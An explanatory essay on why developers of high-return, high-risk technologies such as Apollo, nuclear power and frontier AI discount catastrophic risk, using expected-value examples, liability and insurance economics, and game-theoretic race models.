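# Why High-Return, High-Risk Technologies Resist Restraint

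## What restraint is and what it means to discount a risk

Some technologies could bring large economic, military or political returns but carry a small or unknown chance of catastrophe. Examples include nuclear weapons, gene editing and the most capable AI models. Anyone able to build such a technology must decide whether to go ahead, go more slowly or leave it alone, and the gains are usually easier to see than the danger.

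The United States faced a choice of this kind during the Apollo program. In 1962 the astronomer Carl Sagan warned of a remote possibility that lunar explorers would bring back organisms able to destroy life on Earth, as Carter recounts in *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (2001). A committee of several federal agencies wanted the returning Apollo 11 capsule to stay sealed until it was aboard the recovery ship. NASA feared that the crew would be hurt, because the closed cabin would grow dangerously hot and a crane might swing the capsule into the ship's side. It decided to open the hatch at sea, and on July 24, 1969 the three astronauts climbed out into a raft. No harm followed, because the Moon has no life. According to *When Biospheres Collide* (2015), an official NASA history, the agency consistently put preventing injury to the astronauts ahead of preventing a very unlikely disaster for the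 whole planet.

### Restraint and its forms

Restraint is a decision to delay, slow, limit or forgo a technology that someone could develop or use. The researcher Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), keeps the word for decisions to withhold a technology indefinitely. The wider sense also takes in temporary measures, which make up much of the current argument about AI. Restraint comes in five main forms:

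- A delay moves a step to a later date. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's security and its alignment (how reliably it acts as its makers intend), as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.
- A speed limit caps how fast a technology may scale up, and the cap moves as evidence arrives. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general models of its time, in research on making later models more capable. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presents this as a small step toward a speed limit, and the wait could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).
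- A moratorium halts a kind of work for a fixed time or until some condition holds. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls for a pause in AI research and development while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown.
- A ban on use leaves the knowledge in place and forbids some application of it. Treaties ended the military weather-control programs of the Vietnam War era.
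- A ban on development forbids the building itself. States that join the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promise never to develop such weapons.

A technology can go unused for reasons other than restraint. Weavers worked for some five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, and Maas attributes the delay to nobody noticing the opportunity. English investors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Governments gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft partly because of the danger and partly because of the cost, so the number of past cases of restraint depends on how large a part caution must play for a case to count.

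### Weighing a small chance of a very large loss

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm so large that nobody could compensate for it or easily reverse it, up to human extinction. The usual way to set such a chance against a likely gain is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add the results. For a gain G, a loss L and a probability p of the loss,

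expected value = (1 − p) × G − p × L.

Suppose a project has a 99% chance of earning $1 billion and a 1% chance of doing $200 billion of damage. Its expected value is minus $1.01 billion ($0.99 billion from the gain minus $2 billion from the damage), so it is a bad bet even though it will almost certainly make money.

The break-even probability is G / (G + L), here 1 in 201, or about half a percent. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1% should stop, while someone who puts it at 0.3% should go ahead and expect to gain about $0.4 billion. If the disaster has never happened, there are no past cases to show which of them is right. The outcome will not settle it either, because even if the chance is 1%, about 99 of every 100 developers who took this bet would collect the gain and could cite it as proof of good judgment. The historian Dagomar Degroot made a similar point about Apollo, writing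 that NASA's quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed" (quoted in Space.com's *The Apollo moon landing was real, but NASA's quarantine procedure was not*).

Calculating expected value requires a figure for the loss, and there is no agreed figure for human extinction. Expected value is still the simplest standard for judging whether someone has given a danger too little weight.

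### Three ways to discount a risk, and one way to accept it

Risk discounting means giving a possible catastrophe less weight in a decision than its probability and size warrant. In the example above, the danger warrants a weight of $2 billion, so anyone who gives it less is discounting it. Time discounting, a separate practice, means giving a benefit or harm less weight because it comes later.

A developer can arrive at "go ahead" by several routes. The table starts from the same project and changes one thing at a time.

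| Situation | What changes | Result of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's losses count in full | Nothing | −$1.01 billion |
| The loss falls on others | The developer owns $5 billion and can lose no more than that | +$0.94 billion for the developer |
| Stopping alone seems useless | A rival will run the same risk anyway, so stopping still leaves an expected loss of $2 billion | $0.99 billion better than stopping |
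| The probability is underestimated | The developer believes the chance is 0.1% | +$0.80 billion, as the developer sees it |
| The risk is fully counted and accepted | The gain is $3 billion | +$0.97 billion |

The row about the rival assumes that the developer cares about the whole loss, earns nothing if it stops, and adds no further danger by joining in.

When the loss falls on others, the developer may know the odds perfectly well, and the problem is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who did not make the decision. Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, writes that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable private parties, while its harms tend to be delayed, diffuse and collective. In the Apollo case, the whole world's population shared the risk, but only US officials had a say in it. Even the officials charged with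 protecting the public gave up most of their power to object. Under an agreement of August 1967, the regulatory agencies could take no action affecting the lunar program without a unanimous recommendation from the committee, on which NASA had seats.

A developer who believes that stopping alone is useless may care about everyone's losses and still go ahead, because the danger looks the same whichever way they decide. Maas reports the common worry that a cautious developer would yield the field to less scrupulous ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) similarly warns that not building AI could place it in the hands of authoritarian powers. This reasoning is sound only to the extent that rivals will do the same thing regardless, which is disputed. Lifland, for example, wants a pause partly because it would signal seriousness to China. A similar fatalism can take hold inside one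 government. Wolf Vishniac, a member of the Apollo quarantine committee, complained that the program's "irresistible progress" was brushing aside "inconvenient restraints" that the committee thought essential.

Underestimating the probability is an error about the facts, as happened with Apollo. The committee first approved the exit at sea in October 1966, reasoning that the capsule's air system would filter out dust and germs during the flight home. According to the National Academies' *A History of the Lunar Receiving Laboratory*, that analysis left out the dust the astronauts would track into the cabin. On the actual mission, the dust clung to every surface it touched, and the vacuum brush did not remove it well. Lunar material was therefore more likely to reach the ocean than the planners had assumed, whatever the chance that it contained anything alive. John Stonesifer, who worked on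 the recovery, thought that NASA did not believe contamination would occur. Interests can bias such estimates. Parson cites Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argue that political pressure leads fisheries authorities to settle scientific uncertainty optimistically, in favor of a larger catch.

In the remaining situation, the decision-maker gives the danger its full weight and goes ahead anyway, because the gain is large enough or because the alternatives are also dangerous. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims to be in this position. He writes that no choice can bring the risks of AI to zero, that the right choices can make them very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years. If Lifland is right, Amodei is underestimating the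 risk. They could classify the decision differently even if they shared the same values.

People can openly accept a risk without fully counting it. NASA's written guidelines put preserving human life above quarantine and allowed doctors to move an astronaut out of isolation in a medical emergency that the laboratory could not handle. But sudden illness in a returning astronaut was also the most likely sign of the infection the quarantine was meant to contain.

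### Who receives the returns

The pressure to go ahead with a technology depends on what kind of return it offers, because each kind goes to different people. Economic returns go first to the owners and employees of the firm that builds it. Customers and the wider public benefit later, through better or cheaper products. Some of that benefit is an externality, meaning the firm is not paid for it, so a developer may undercount the good it does as well as the harm.

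Military returns go to a state and its armed forces. They are largely relative, since a weapon or a lead in technology brings an advantage only over someone who lacks it. So fear of a rival's lead can matter more than any use the technology has. Vice President Lyndon Johnson defended the Moon program in 1963 by saying that Americans would not "go to bed each night by the light of a Communist moon".

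Political returns go to leaders who can claim an achievement, to their parties, and, more loosely, to the nation that gains standing. When President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing before 1970, he told Congress that no space project of the period would be "more impressive to mankind". Smaller political returns count too, as when members of Congress argued over whether the quarantine laboratory should go to Texas, which already had a large space center, or to a region with fewer contracts.

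These returns can fade at different rates. By the mid-1960s the military case for Apollo had weakened, because the Soviet Union had turned its attention to flights near Earth and Johnson, by then president, no longer feared that it would take control of the Moon. But Kennedy's deadline remained. In April 1969 David Sencer, the quarantine committee's chairman, told NASA that opening the capsule at sea violated the concept of biological containment, but he agreed to the plan anyway. NASA's history suggests that he may not have wanted to be remembered as the man who made the country miss its goal.

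### The Collingridge dilemma

A decision-maker who felt none of these pressures would still face a timing problem. The British scholar David Collingridge called this the "dilemma of control" in *The social control of technology* (1980), and others now call it the Collingridge dilemma. He wrote that "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, 2018). By the time a technology's harms are plain, changing it has become expensive and slow.

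His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but nobody could have predicted smog or the trouble with leaded gasoline. Decades later everyone could see the harm, but by then whole economies depended on the car. As Parson explains, groups also acquire an interest in keeping a technology as it matures. The Apollo quarantine went through the same sequence in about eighteen months. When the committee returned to the question of dust in April 1968, NASA's Houston center had already committed itself to the mission plan. Its engineers considered a system to filter the air the capsule would vent on its way down but rejected it because it weighed 30 pounds.

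Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can judge how much to spend on it without the foresight that Collingridge rules out. Croy adds that ignorance comes in degrees. Forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the effects of electric cars than anyone in 1908 could have said about cars in general.

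The record of the last few decades supports a milder version of the dilemma. Parson points out that new technologies often do harm through familiar channels, such as pollutants, which regulators already know how to measure and limit. Collingridge considered nuclear power the strongest example of his dilemma, but Parson counts it as a success of risk management because operators could build several layers of protection into a small number of closely watched plants. In many other cases, such as dirty cars, control arrived late and then caught up. Parson cautions that catching up works only where nature is forgiving and the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible. Catastrophic risks by definition don't meet this condition, and Collingridge's own remedy fails for them too, since nobody can correct a mistake of that size afterwards.

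For such risks, restraint helps only if it comes early, when there is little evidence of harm and the promised benefits are vivid. That leaves it open to the innovation objection, the claim that people should reject a restraint because it would slow, displace or prevent valuable innovation.

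## When developers keep the gains and others bear the losses

A developer that collects much of the gain but would bear only a small part of the damage may take a bet that is terrible for everyone else. Most companies are in that position because of limited liability, which means a developer can lose no more than it owns, however large the harm. Company law protects the shareholders' other property, and bankruptcy wipes out the debts the company cannot pay.

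### A good bet for the firm and a bad one for society

Suppose a new technology will, if it works, earn its developer $10 billion and bring the public another $40 billion in benefits. If it goes wrong, it will do $10 trillion of damage. The developer owns $20 billion, so it can pay for at most 0.2% of the damage. If it weighs only its own gains and losses, it will ignore the other 99.8%, however likely the disaster is.

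At a 1% chance of disaster, the two expected values are:

firm: 0.99 × $10 billion − 0.01 × $20 billion = $9.7 billion

society: 0.99 × $50 billion − 0.01 × $10,000 billion = −$50.5 billion

Society's figure includes the firm's own gain. The table repeats the sum for a project ten times safer.

| Chance of disaster | Firm expects | Society expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +$9.70 billion | −$50.5 billion |
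| 0.1% | +$9.97 billion | +$39.95 billion |
| Value of the tenfold cut in risk | $0.27 billion | $90.45 billion |

The firm goes ahead in both cases. It breaks even when the probability of a loss is 10 / (10 + 20), or one in three, while society breaks even at 50 / (50 + 10,000), or about half a percent. If the probability is between those two figures, the firm expects to profit from a project that society would be better off without.

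The last row matters even for projects that ought to proceed. If the tenfold cut required $1 billion of safety work, the firm would not pay for it, even though society would get back about ninety times that amount.

A disaster of this size could also kill people at the firm and their families, which gives them a reason beyond money to be cautious. The table leaves this out, but these deaths would be a tiny part of the total loss.

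### The judgment-proof problem

The standard analysis of this gap is the economist Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A party is "judgment proof" if it cannot pay in full what a court finds it owes. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000, who will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Likewise, an electric company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and may spend too little on safety once the plant is running.

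Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and L the damage. Society does best when x + p(x)L is smallest. A risk-neutral firm whose assets y are smaller than L minimizes x + p(x)y instead. A given cut in the probability is therefore worth only y/L as much to the firm as to society. In Shavell's model, firms with very few assets take no care, and care rises as assets grow.

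This result assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell shows that negligence gives a poorly funded firm a stronger incentive to take care, because enough care frees it from liability. The difference is slight when the loss is as large as in the example, where the most the firm would pay for the tenfold cut rises from $0.27 billion to $0.29 billion.

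According to one argument, the risk of bankruptcy can instead encourage a firm to spend more on safety. The firm might otherwise have lost that money to its victims, so safety is in effect cheaper for it. Trout (2025) reports this argument in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* but adds, following Shavell, that the effect is small when the accident is very unlikely. Catastrophic accidents usually are very unlikely.

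The best evidence that firms behave as the theory predicts comes from Texas oil and gas. Before 2001, many small drillers could avoid paying their environmental costs by going bankrupt. The state then required every producer to post a bond, which most small firms did by paying an insurer to cover cleanup costs if they failed. Each firm had to comply when it renewed its annual license, on a date that depended on when it had first applied. Because the timing was close to random, Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, could separate the effect of the rule from other changes in the industry.

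About 6% of producers left the market at once, nearly 70% above the normal exit rate. Those that left were mostly small and tended to have poor environmental records. Among the firms that stayed, the smallest 80% cut oil production by about 4% on average, while the largest 20% did not change theirs. Fewer firms abandoned wells without plugging them, and blowouts and violations of water rules fell substantially. The published version of the study, Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), adds that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

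### Losses that courts and insurers cannot price

The Texas rule worked because insurers could estimate the cost of an abandoned well and afford to pay it. They could do neither for a loss of $10 trillion. At a 1% risk, a fair premium for full cover would be $100 billion, ten times what the firm hopes to earn.

A firm that is indifferent to risk will not buy liability insurance if its assets are smaller than the losses it could cause, because part of the premium would pay for losses it would never have borne. In Shavell's example, a party with $30,000 in assets that bought $100,000 of coverage would spend 70% of its premium this way.

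Insurers also lack the money. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, puts the limit of commercial cover for a single firm at about $20 billion, spread over several policies. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, roughly a ninth of the loss in the example. An insurer that sold full cover would itself be judgment proof, and it would have to guess at the price because there are no past claims for a disaster that has never happened. Insurers usually respond by excluding such events. Trout expects existing policies to exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and regards extinction as plainly uninsurable.

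Courts have a harder time making developers bear the losses because they normally set damages after the harm, when they can take only what the defendant still has. If the harm is human extinction, no one will be left to sue or to hear the case.

### The Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power shows what a legislature can do when private insurance runs out. The prevailing view in the 1950s was that utilities and reactor suppliers would need a limit on their liability before they could build a commercial industry. Congress provided one in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out how the system pays for harm to the public:

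- Each plant site carries $500 million of private liability insurance, the most that the market offers.
- If the damage is greater, the owners of all large reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the pool, this adds $15.0 billion.
- A 5% surcharge can raise each reactor's share to $165.9 million and the total to about $16.3 billion.

The Price-Anderson Act caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident. Congress would have to approve any further compensation, and the Act names no source for the money. In return for the cap, owners accept all liability for nuclear damage and give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release. The number of reactors in the industry's compensation pool has barely changed. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) counts 94 licensed reactors, and a closed one in California still takes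 part.

The cap is high enough for any accident the United States has had. Claims and legal costs from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 came to about $71 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. But the cap is too low for an accident like the one at Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors released radiation and damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion. The cap for a similar three-reactor accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion.

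Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters answer that victims are assured of payment and may get it faster than through ordinary lawsuits. Both can be right, since a fund can reliably pay victims up to $16.3 billion and still leave owners with too little reason to prevent a $90 billion accident.

The pool weakens the incentive to be careful, because a careless owner pays the same share per reactor as a careful one, though the careless owner loses its plant as well. But the pool also gives every owner a financial reason to worry about the safety of everyone else's reactors.

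Small reactors get easier terms. Those below 100 megawatts stay out of the shared pool, so a single policy of up to $74 million could cover a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors. The federal government would pay damages above the insurance until the total reached the $560 million liability limit.

### When benefits spill over too

Limited liability leads developers to take too much risk, and so to underinvest in safety, but another externality can lead them to underinvest in innovation. In the example, the public receives $40 billion of the $50 billion gain, and the firm cannot charge for it. Firms miss out on part of the gain because rivals copy successful designs and customers often pay less than a product is worth to them. A firm that captures only part of the benefit will pass up some projects that would be good for society.

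Let s be the share of the total benefit that the developer captures and k the share of the total loss that it bears. The developer breaks even when the odds of disaster are s/k times the odds at which society breaks even. It therefore accepts too much risk if s is greater than k, and too little if s is smaller.

In the example, the firm captures 20% of the benefit (s) and bears 0.2% of the loss (k), so it will accept odds a hundred times worse than society should. It would still take too much risk if it captured only 1% of the benefit. Spillovers are more likely to outweigh uncompensated harm when the firm could pay for the worst plausible harm and courts could trace it, because k is then close to 100%. This is the case for a household appliance that might injure its buyers. Buyers who can judge its safety will also pay more for a safer model, which gives the maker another reason to take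 care. Bystanders harmed by a catastrophe can't influence the developer through what they buy.

Making the firm pay for all losses would therefore not fully solve the problem. At a 0.1% risk, it would then expect to lose $10 million and would abandon a project worth almost $40 billion to society. Spillovers are also not always a reason to go faster. Trout argues that AI developers spend too little on safety research partly because much of the benefit goes to their competitors.

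In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) give a general model of an overbold developer. Society's payoff v depends on the scale of the technology and on whether it turns out to be beneficial or harmful. The developer's payoff is g(v), where g(0) = 0 and g is increasing and convex, meaning that its slope never falls as v rises. They suggest that g could be convex because the developer escapes part of the harm or collects a disproportionate share of the gains.

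In the worked example, the firm's payoff is a convex function g of society's payoff v. When society loses $10 trillion, the firm loses $20 billion, or 0.2 cents per dollar. When society gains $50 billion, the firm gains $10 billion, or 20 cents per dollar. Because g is convex, the average of g(v) is at least g of the average of v. So whenever society expects to gain from a project, the developer does too, but the developer may also expect to gain when society expects to lose. Koh and Sanguanmoo use this to argue for a speed limit on new technologies. Their assumption excludes developers with concave payoffs, who bear a larger share of the losses than they receive of the gains.

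### Officials and commanders

Officials do not personally pay damages, and their gains are votes, promotion or a place in history. The most they normally lose in a disaster is their career. Limited time in office also reduces their risk of being blamed. If a project carries a 1% chance of disaster spread evenly over twenty years, an official who leaves after four years faces only about a 0.2% chance that it will happen while they are in office. Even an official who does not discount future harm may know that a successor will take the blame for a disaster in ten years.

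The Price-Anderson Act defers costs in this way. In 2024 Congress extended the authority to cover new reactors by about forty years, to the end of 2065, and left any costs above the cap for a later Congress to deal with. Japanese institutions, with their own money at stake, balked at financing a $40 billion project to build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama because they feared liability for a meltdown. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick personally assured Japan that it would not be liable, but no one had put the promise into legal terms by July 2026, according to a Financial Times report carried in nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026).

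Military programs can separate the people who decide from the people who could be harmed even further. A commander gets credit for a new weapon and blame for not having it when it is needed, while civilians, many of them abroad or not yet born, share the danger. The US Department of Energy covers the entire public liability of the contractors that run its nuclear facilities, including its weapons laboratories, so taxpayers would pay any claims. The department can still fine contractors for breaking safety rules, and their directors and employees can face criminal charges for knowing and willful violations.

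Political incentives can also produce too much caution. A regulator who approves a harmful product gets the blame, while few people notice the benefits lost when a regulator rejects a good one. Whether an official is too lax or too cautious depends on what voters or superiors can see while the official is still in the job.

### Proposed remedies

Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove carelessness, which is hard when nobody yet knows what proper care for a new technology would be. But the worked example already assumes strict liability, and the firm's break-even probability is still far above society's. Courts could raise the cap by making parent companies or investors pay. If a parent company with $500 billion were also liable, the firm's break-even probability would fall from one in three to about 2%, still four times society's.

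Requiring firms to hold enough assets to cover the harm would amount to a ban in this case, since no firm owns $10 trillion. Even for smaller risks, Shavell objects that such a rule shuts out firms that could pay the expected loss but not the worst possible one. A chemical plant might have an expected loss of $100,000 and a worst case of several million dollars.

Compulsory insurance turns a distant loss into a yearly premium. Its effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful the firm is and charge careful firms less. Shavell shows that when the insurer cannot observe care, a fully insured firm may take less of it than an uninsured one, because it no longer has even its own assets at risk. Insurers have begun to sell policies specifically for AI, and *Acting with AI* (2026) similarly warns against relying on insurance alone.

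Trout favors requiring AI developers to insure only against catastrophic risks, through a single specialized insurer that they would ideally own. The insurer could inspect its members and pay for shared safety research. Trout does not expect it to do much about judgment-proofness at the largest companies, since they could already pay a $20 billion claim. Trout hopes that preventing insurable disasters would also make uninsurable ones less likely, but this would work only if the two have common causes.

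The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for near misses involving AI, which would let courts act before a catastrophe. When a small accident shows that a developer risked a much larger one, the court would increase the damages to reflect the larger one. But a firm still can't pay more than it has. If the firm in the example had a 10% chance of a near miss that cost it its entire $20 billion, it would expect to lose about $2 billion more and would still go ahead. The chance would have to be nearly one in two to deter it. The remedy therefore suits technologies for which smaller accidents usually come before a catastrophe, and it gives developers a strong reason to hide those accidents.

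A government could instead charge for the risk in advance. Trout suggests that the state could act as insurer of last resort and collect premiums based on risk, which for extinction would in effect be a tax. In the example, the charge would be $100 billion at a 1% risk and $10 billion at 0.1%, so the firm would be charged $90 billion less for the safer project. For that project to go ahead, the government would also have to pay the firm for some of the $40 billion that goes to the public. Both sums depend on an estimate of the risk, which the developer often knows more about than the government does.

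## How rivals push each other to take more risk

A developer that had to pay for all the damage it caused could still take too much risk if a rival might reach the prize first. The developers would then be in a race, where each gains by moving faster and less carefully than its rivals. Each developer's haste increases the danger to all of them, so they can end up taking a risk that none would choose if they decided together.

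### Two developers and one prize

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or fast. If both are careful, the chance of disaster is 2% and each is equally likely to win. If only one is fast, the chance of disaster is 10% and the fast one wins 80% of the time. If both are fast, the chance of disaster is 20% and each is again equally likely to win. The winner collects the prize only if there is no disaster. If there is a disaster, each developer loses 100, whoever caused it.

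A developer that goes fast against a careful rival therefore has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 62. The table gives one developer's expected payoff in every case, first for a private loss of 100 and then for one of 1,000.

| Developer's choice | Loss 100, rival careful | Loss 100, rival fast | Loss 1,000, rival careful | Loss 1,000, rival fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 47 | 8 | 29 | −82 |
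| Fast | 62 | 20 | −28 | −160 |

When the loss is 100, each developer does better by going fast, whatever the other does. Both therefore go fast and expect 20 each, although they could expect 47 each if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises here even though both developers judge the odds correctly and none of the loss falls on outsiders.

When the loss is below 220, speed is the better choice whatever the rival does. When it is above 287.5, care is always better, so there is no race at a loss of 1,000. Between those figures, each developer does best by choosing the opposite of its rival. A developer that commits to speed early can then force the other to hold back, so each has a reason to look reckless.

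Whether rivals race therefore depends on how much of the loss from a disaster they take into account. If limited liability cuts that amount from 1,000 to 100, two companies that would otherwise both be careful can end up racing.

### The 2013 model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) present the best-known model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*. The model allows any number of teams and treats safety as a matter of degree. They designed it for the race to build the first powerful AI, but they note that it fits other technologies where coming first brings a large advantage.

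Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team can win by being more capable or by skimping on safety, and capability matters more as μ rises.

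A team's payoff is 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company that simply wants the prize has enmity in this sense, even if it is not hostile. On this scale, e in the two-developer example is 100 / (100 + loss), which is one half for a loss of 100 and one eleventh for a loss of 1,000. So racers who count more of the disaster's harm have less enmity, even if their feelings toward each other are the same.

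Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it now carries an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

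s = μ / (e × n), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ / (e × n).

If μ is at least e × n, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

If each team knows only its own capability, the less capable teams skimp more on safety. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The leader therefore takes more risk when the second team is close behind. The next table applies the formulas to a race with μ = 2.

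| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts, so the direction of each effect matters more than its size. Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three cases, and adding teams usually increases it. But when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

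Surprisingly, teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more reason to take risks. Whether it is worse for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the model's other parameters. Knowing everyone's can be safer when skill matters little and enmity is low. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging teams, and they warn that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

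### What later models changed

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in the 2013 model gives every firm a payoff of zero, so it hurts them all equally. A windfall clause is a promise by developers to give away a large part of any extreme profits. It lowers the prize for winning instead of changing the loss from a disaster. In the two-developer example with a loss of 100, care would become the better choice if the winner kept only a third of the prize.

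*To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that the risk falls only on the unsafe developer, rather than everyone sharing in a disaster. Developers need a certain number of rounds to finish. Safe ones pay a cost in each round and move at normal speed, while unsafe ones skip the cost and move faster. The assumption about risk fits a company that might ruin itself with a faulty product better than it fits a catastrophe, in which a rival's haste would harm careful developers along with everyone else.

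The prospect of a shared disaster may also fail to deter anyone. Under investment theory, it is usually better to delay an irreversible step when a mistake would do great harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the fear of coming second can reduce the value of waiting so much that players race however large the catastrophe would be. If a rival will take the same risk anyway, a developer faces the possible loss whether or not it races, so the size of that loss doesn't affect its decision.

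The loss does not cancel in the two-developer example, because a second fast developer raises the chance of disaster from 10% to 20%. Whether a very large loss stops a race therefore depends on whether another racer adds to the danger or only changes who causes it.

Rivalry also affects when developers launch. In a variant of the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the winner's prize is worth π / (r + λ), where π is the yearly profit, r the rate of time discounting and λ the yearly chance of ruin, which depends on the launch date. If r is 3% and another year of work cuts λ from 2% to 1%, each dollar of yearly profit becomes worth $25 instead of $20. The developer should then wait unless the delay would cost it more than a fifth of its profits. A monopolist might lose very little of its profits by waiting a year, but a developer with a close rival might lose them all.

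Other recent work questions whether racing is in governments' interest. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This is consistent with the example when the loss is 1,000, because a country that expects to share in the disaster has a selfish reason to hold back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing to artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual work, as a prisoner's dilemma and then disputes the payoffs. It argues that racing increases several risks, may bring smaller benefits than its supporters think, and makes opponents more likely to race. Whether racing is in a government's interest depends on its actual payoffs, which none of these models can determine.

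### "If we stop, others will go on"

Developers who use this argument usually predict that their rivals will continue and infer that stopping would not make anyone safer. The inference can be wrong even when the prediction is right. In the two-developer example with a loss of 100, a developer that is certain its rival will go fast can still halve the chance of disaster, from 20% to 10%, by choosing care. It goes fast because it wants the prize: care would cut its expected winnings from 40 to 18 and save it only 10 in expected losses.

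Even if rivals are certain to continue, the inference holds only if one more developer adds no danger. A leading developer may add danger in ways that are easy to overlook, because followers can copy its results and have a reason to hurry when they see its progress.

A developer that is safer than its rivals has a stronger argument for staying in the race, since it can claim that its presence reduces the danger. Suppose its technology would carry a 5% risk, its rival's would carry 20%, and each is equally likely to win. The overall risk is 12.5%. If the safer developer quits and the rival carries on as before, the risk rises to 20%. But if the rival was skipping precautions to compete, it may slow down once it is alone. If its risk then falls to 10%, quitting has made everyone safer. The case for staying in therefore depends on how the rival would behave without competition, which supporters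 of staying in seldom try to establish.

Evidence about rivals' intentions is often thin too. American supporters of faster AI development commonly cite China as a reason for it, but Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports evidence that the idea of a race may rest on misconceptions about China's priorities. *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (Hass, 2026) makes the milder criticism that the word "race" oversimplifies both countries' goals. This does not prove that China would stop if the United States did. Chinese companies may have their own aims, and a government can change its mind when it sees a rival succeed.

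People also use the argument that a rival will race ahead against proposals for both sides to pause, where it does not apply. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander, a supporter proposes that the United States and China work together to make a pause possible, with agreed conditions for starting and ending it. The opponent keeps replying that China will race ahead if the United States pauses alone. A fair objection to a mutual pause is that the other side might cheat.

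### What verification changes

In the example with a loss of 100, an agreement to be careful would raise each developer's expected payoff from 20 to 47. But a developer that cheated while the other kept its word would expect 62. Even imperfect inspections can remove this temptation. Let q be the chance that the honest developer discovers the cheating in time to speed up as well, in which case the cheater expects only 20. The expected payoff from cheating is then 62 − 42q, which is less than the 47 from being careful if q is above about 36%.

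Verification deters cheating only if it exposes the cheating in time. If cheating could win the race within weeks, an inspection every six months would not deter anyone. Verification is also of little use with a rival that would rather race than have both sides stop, because that rival would not sign an honest agreement.

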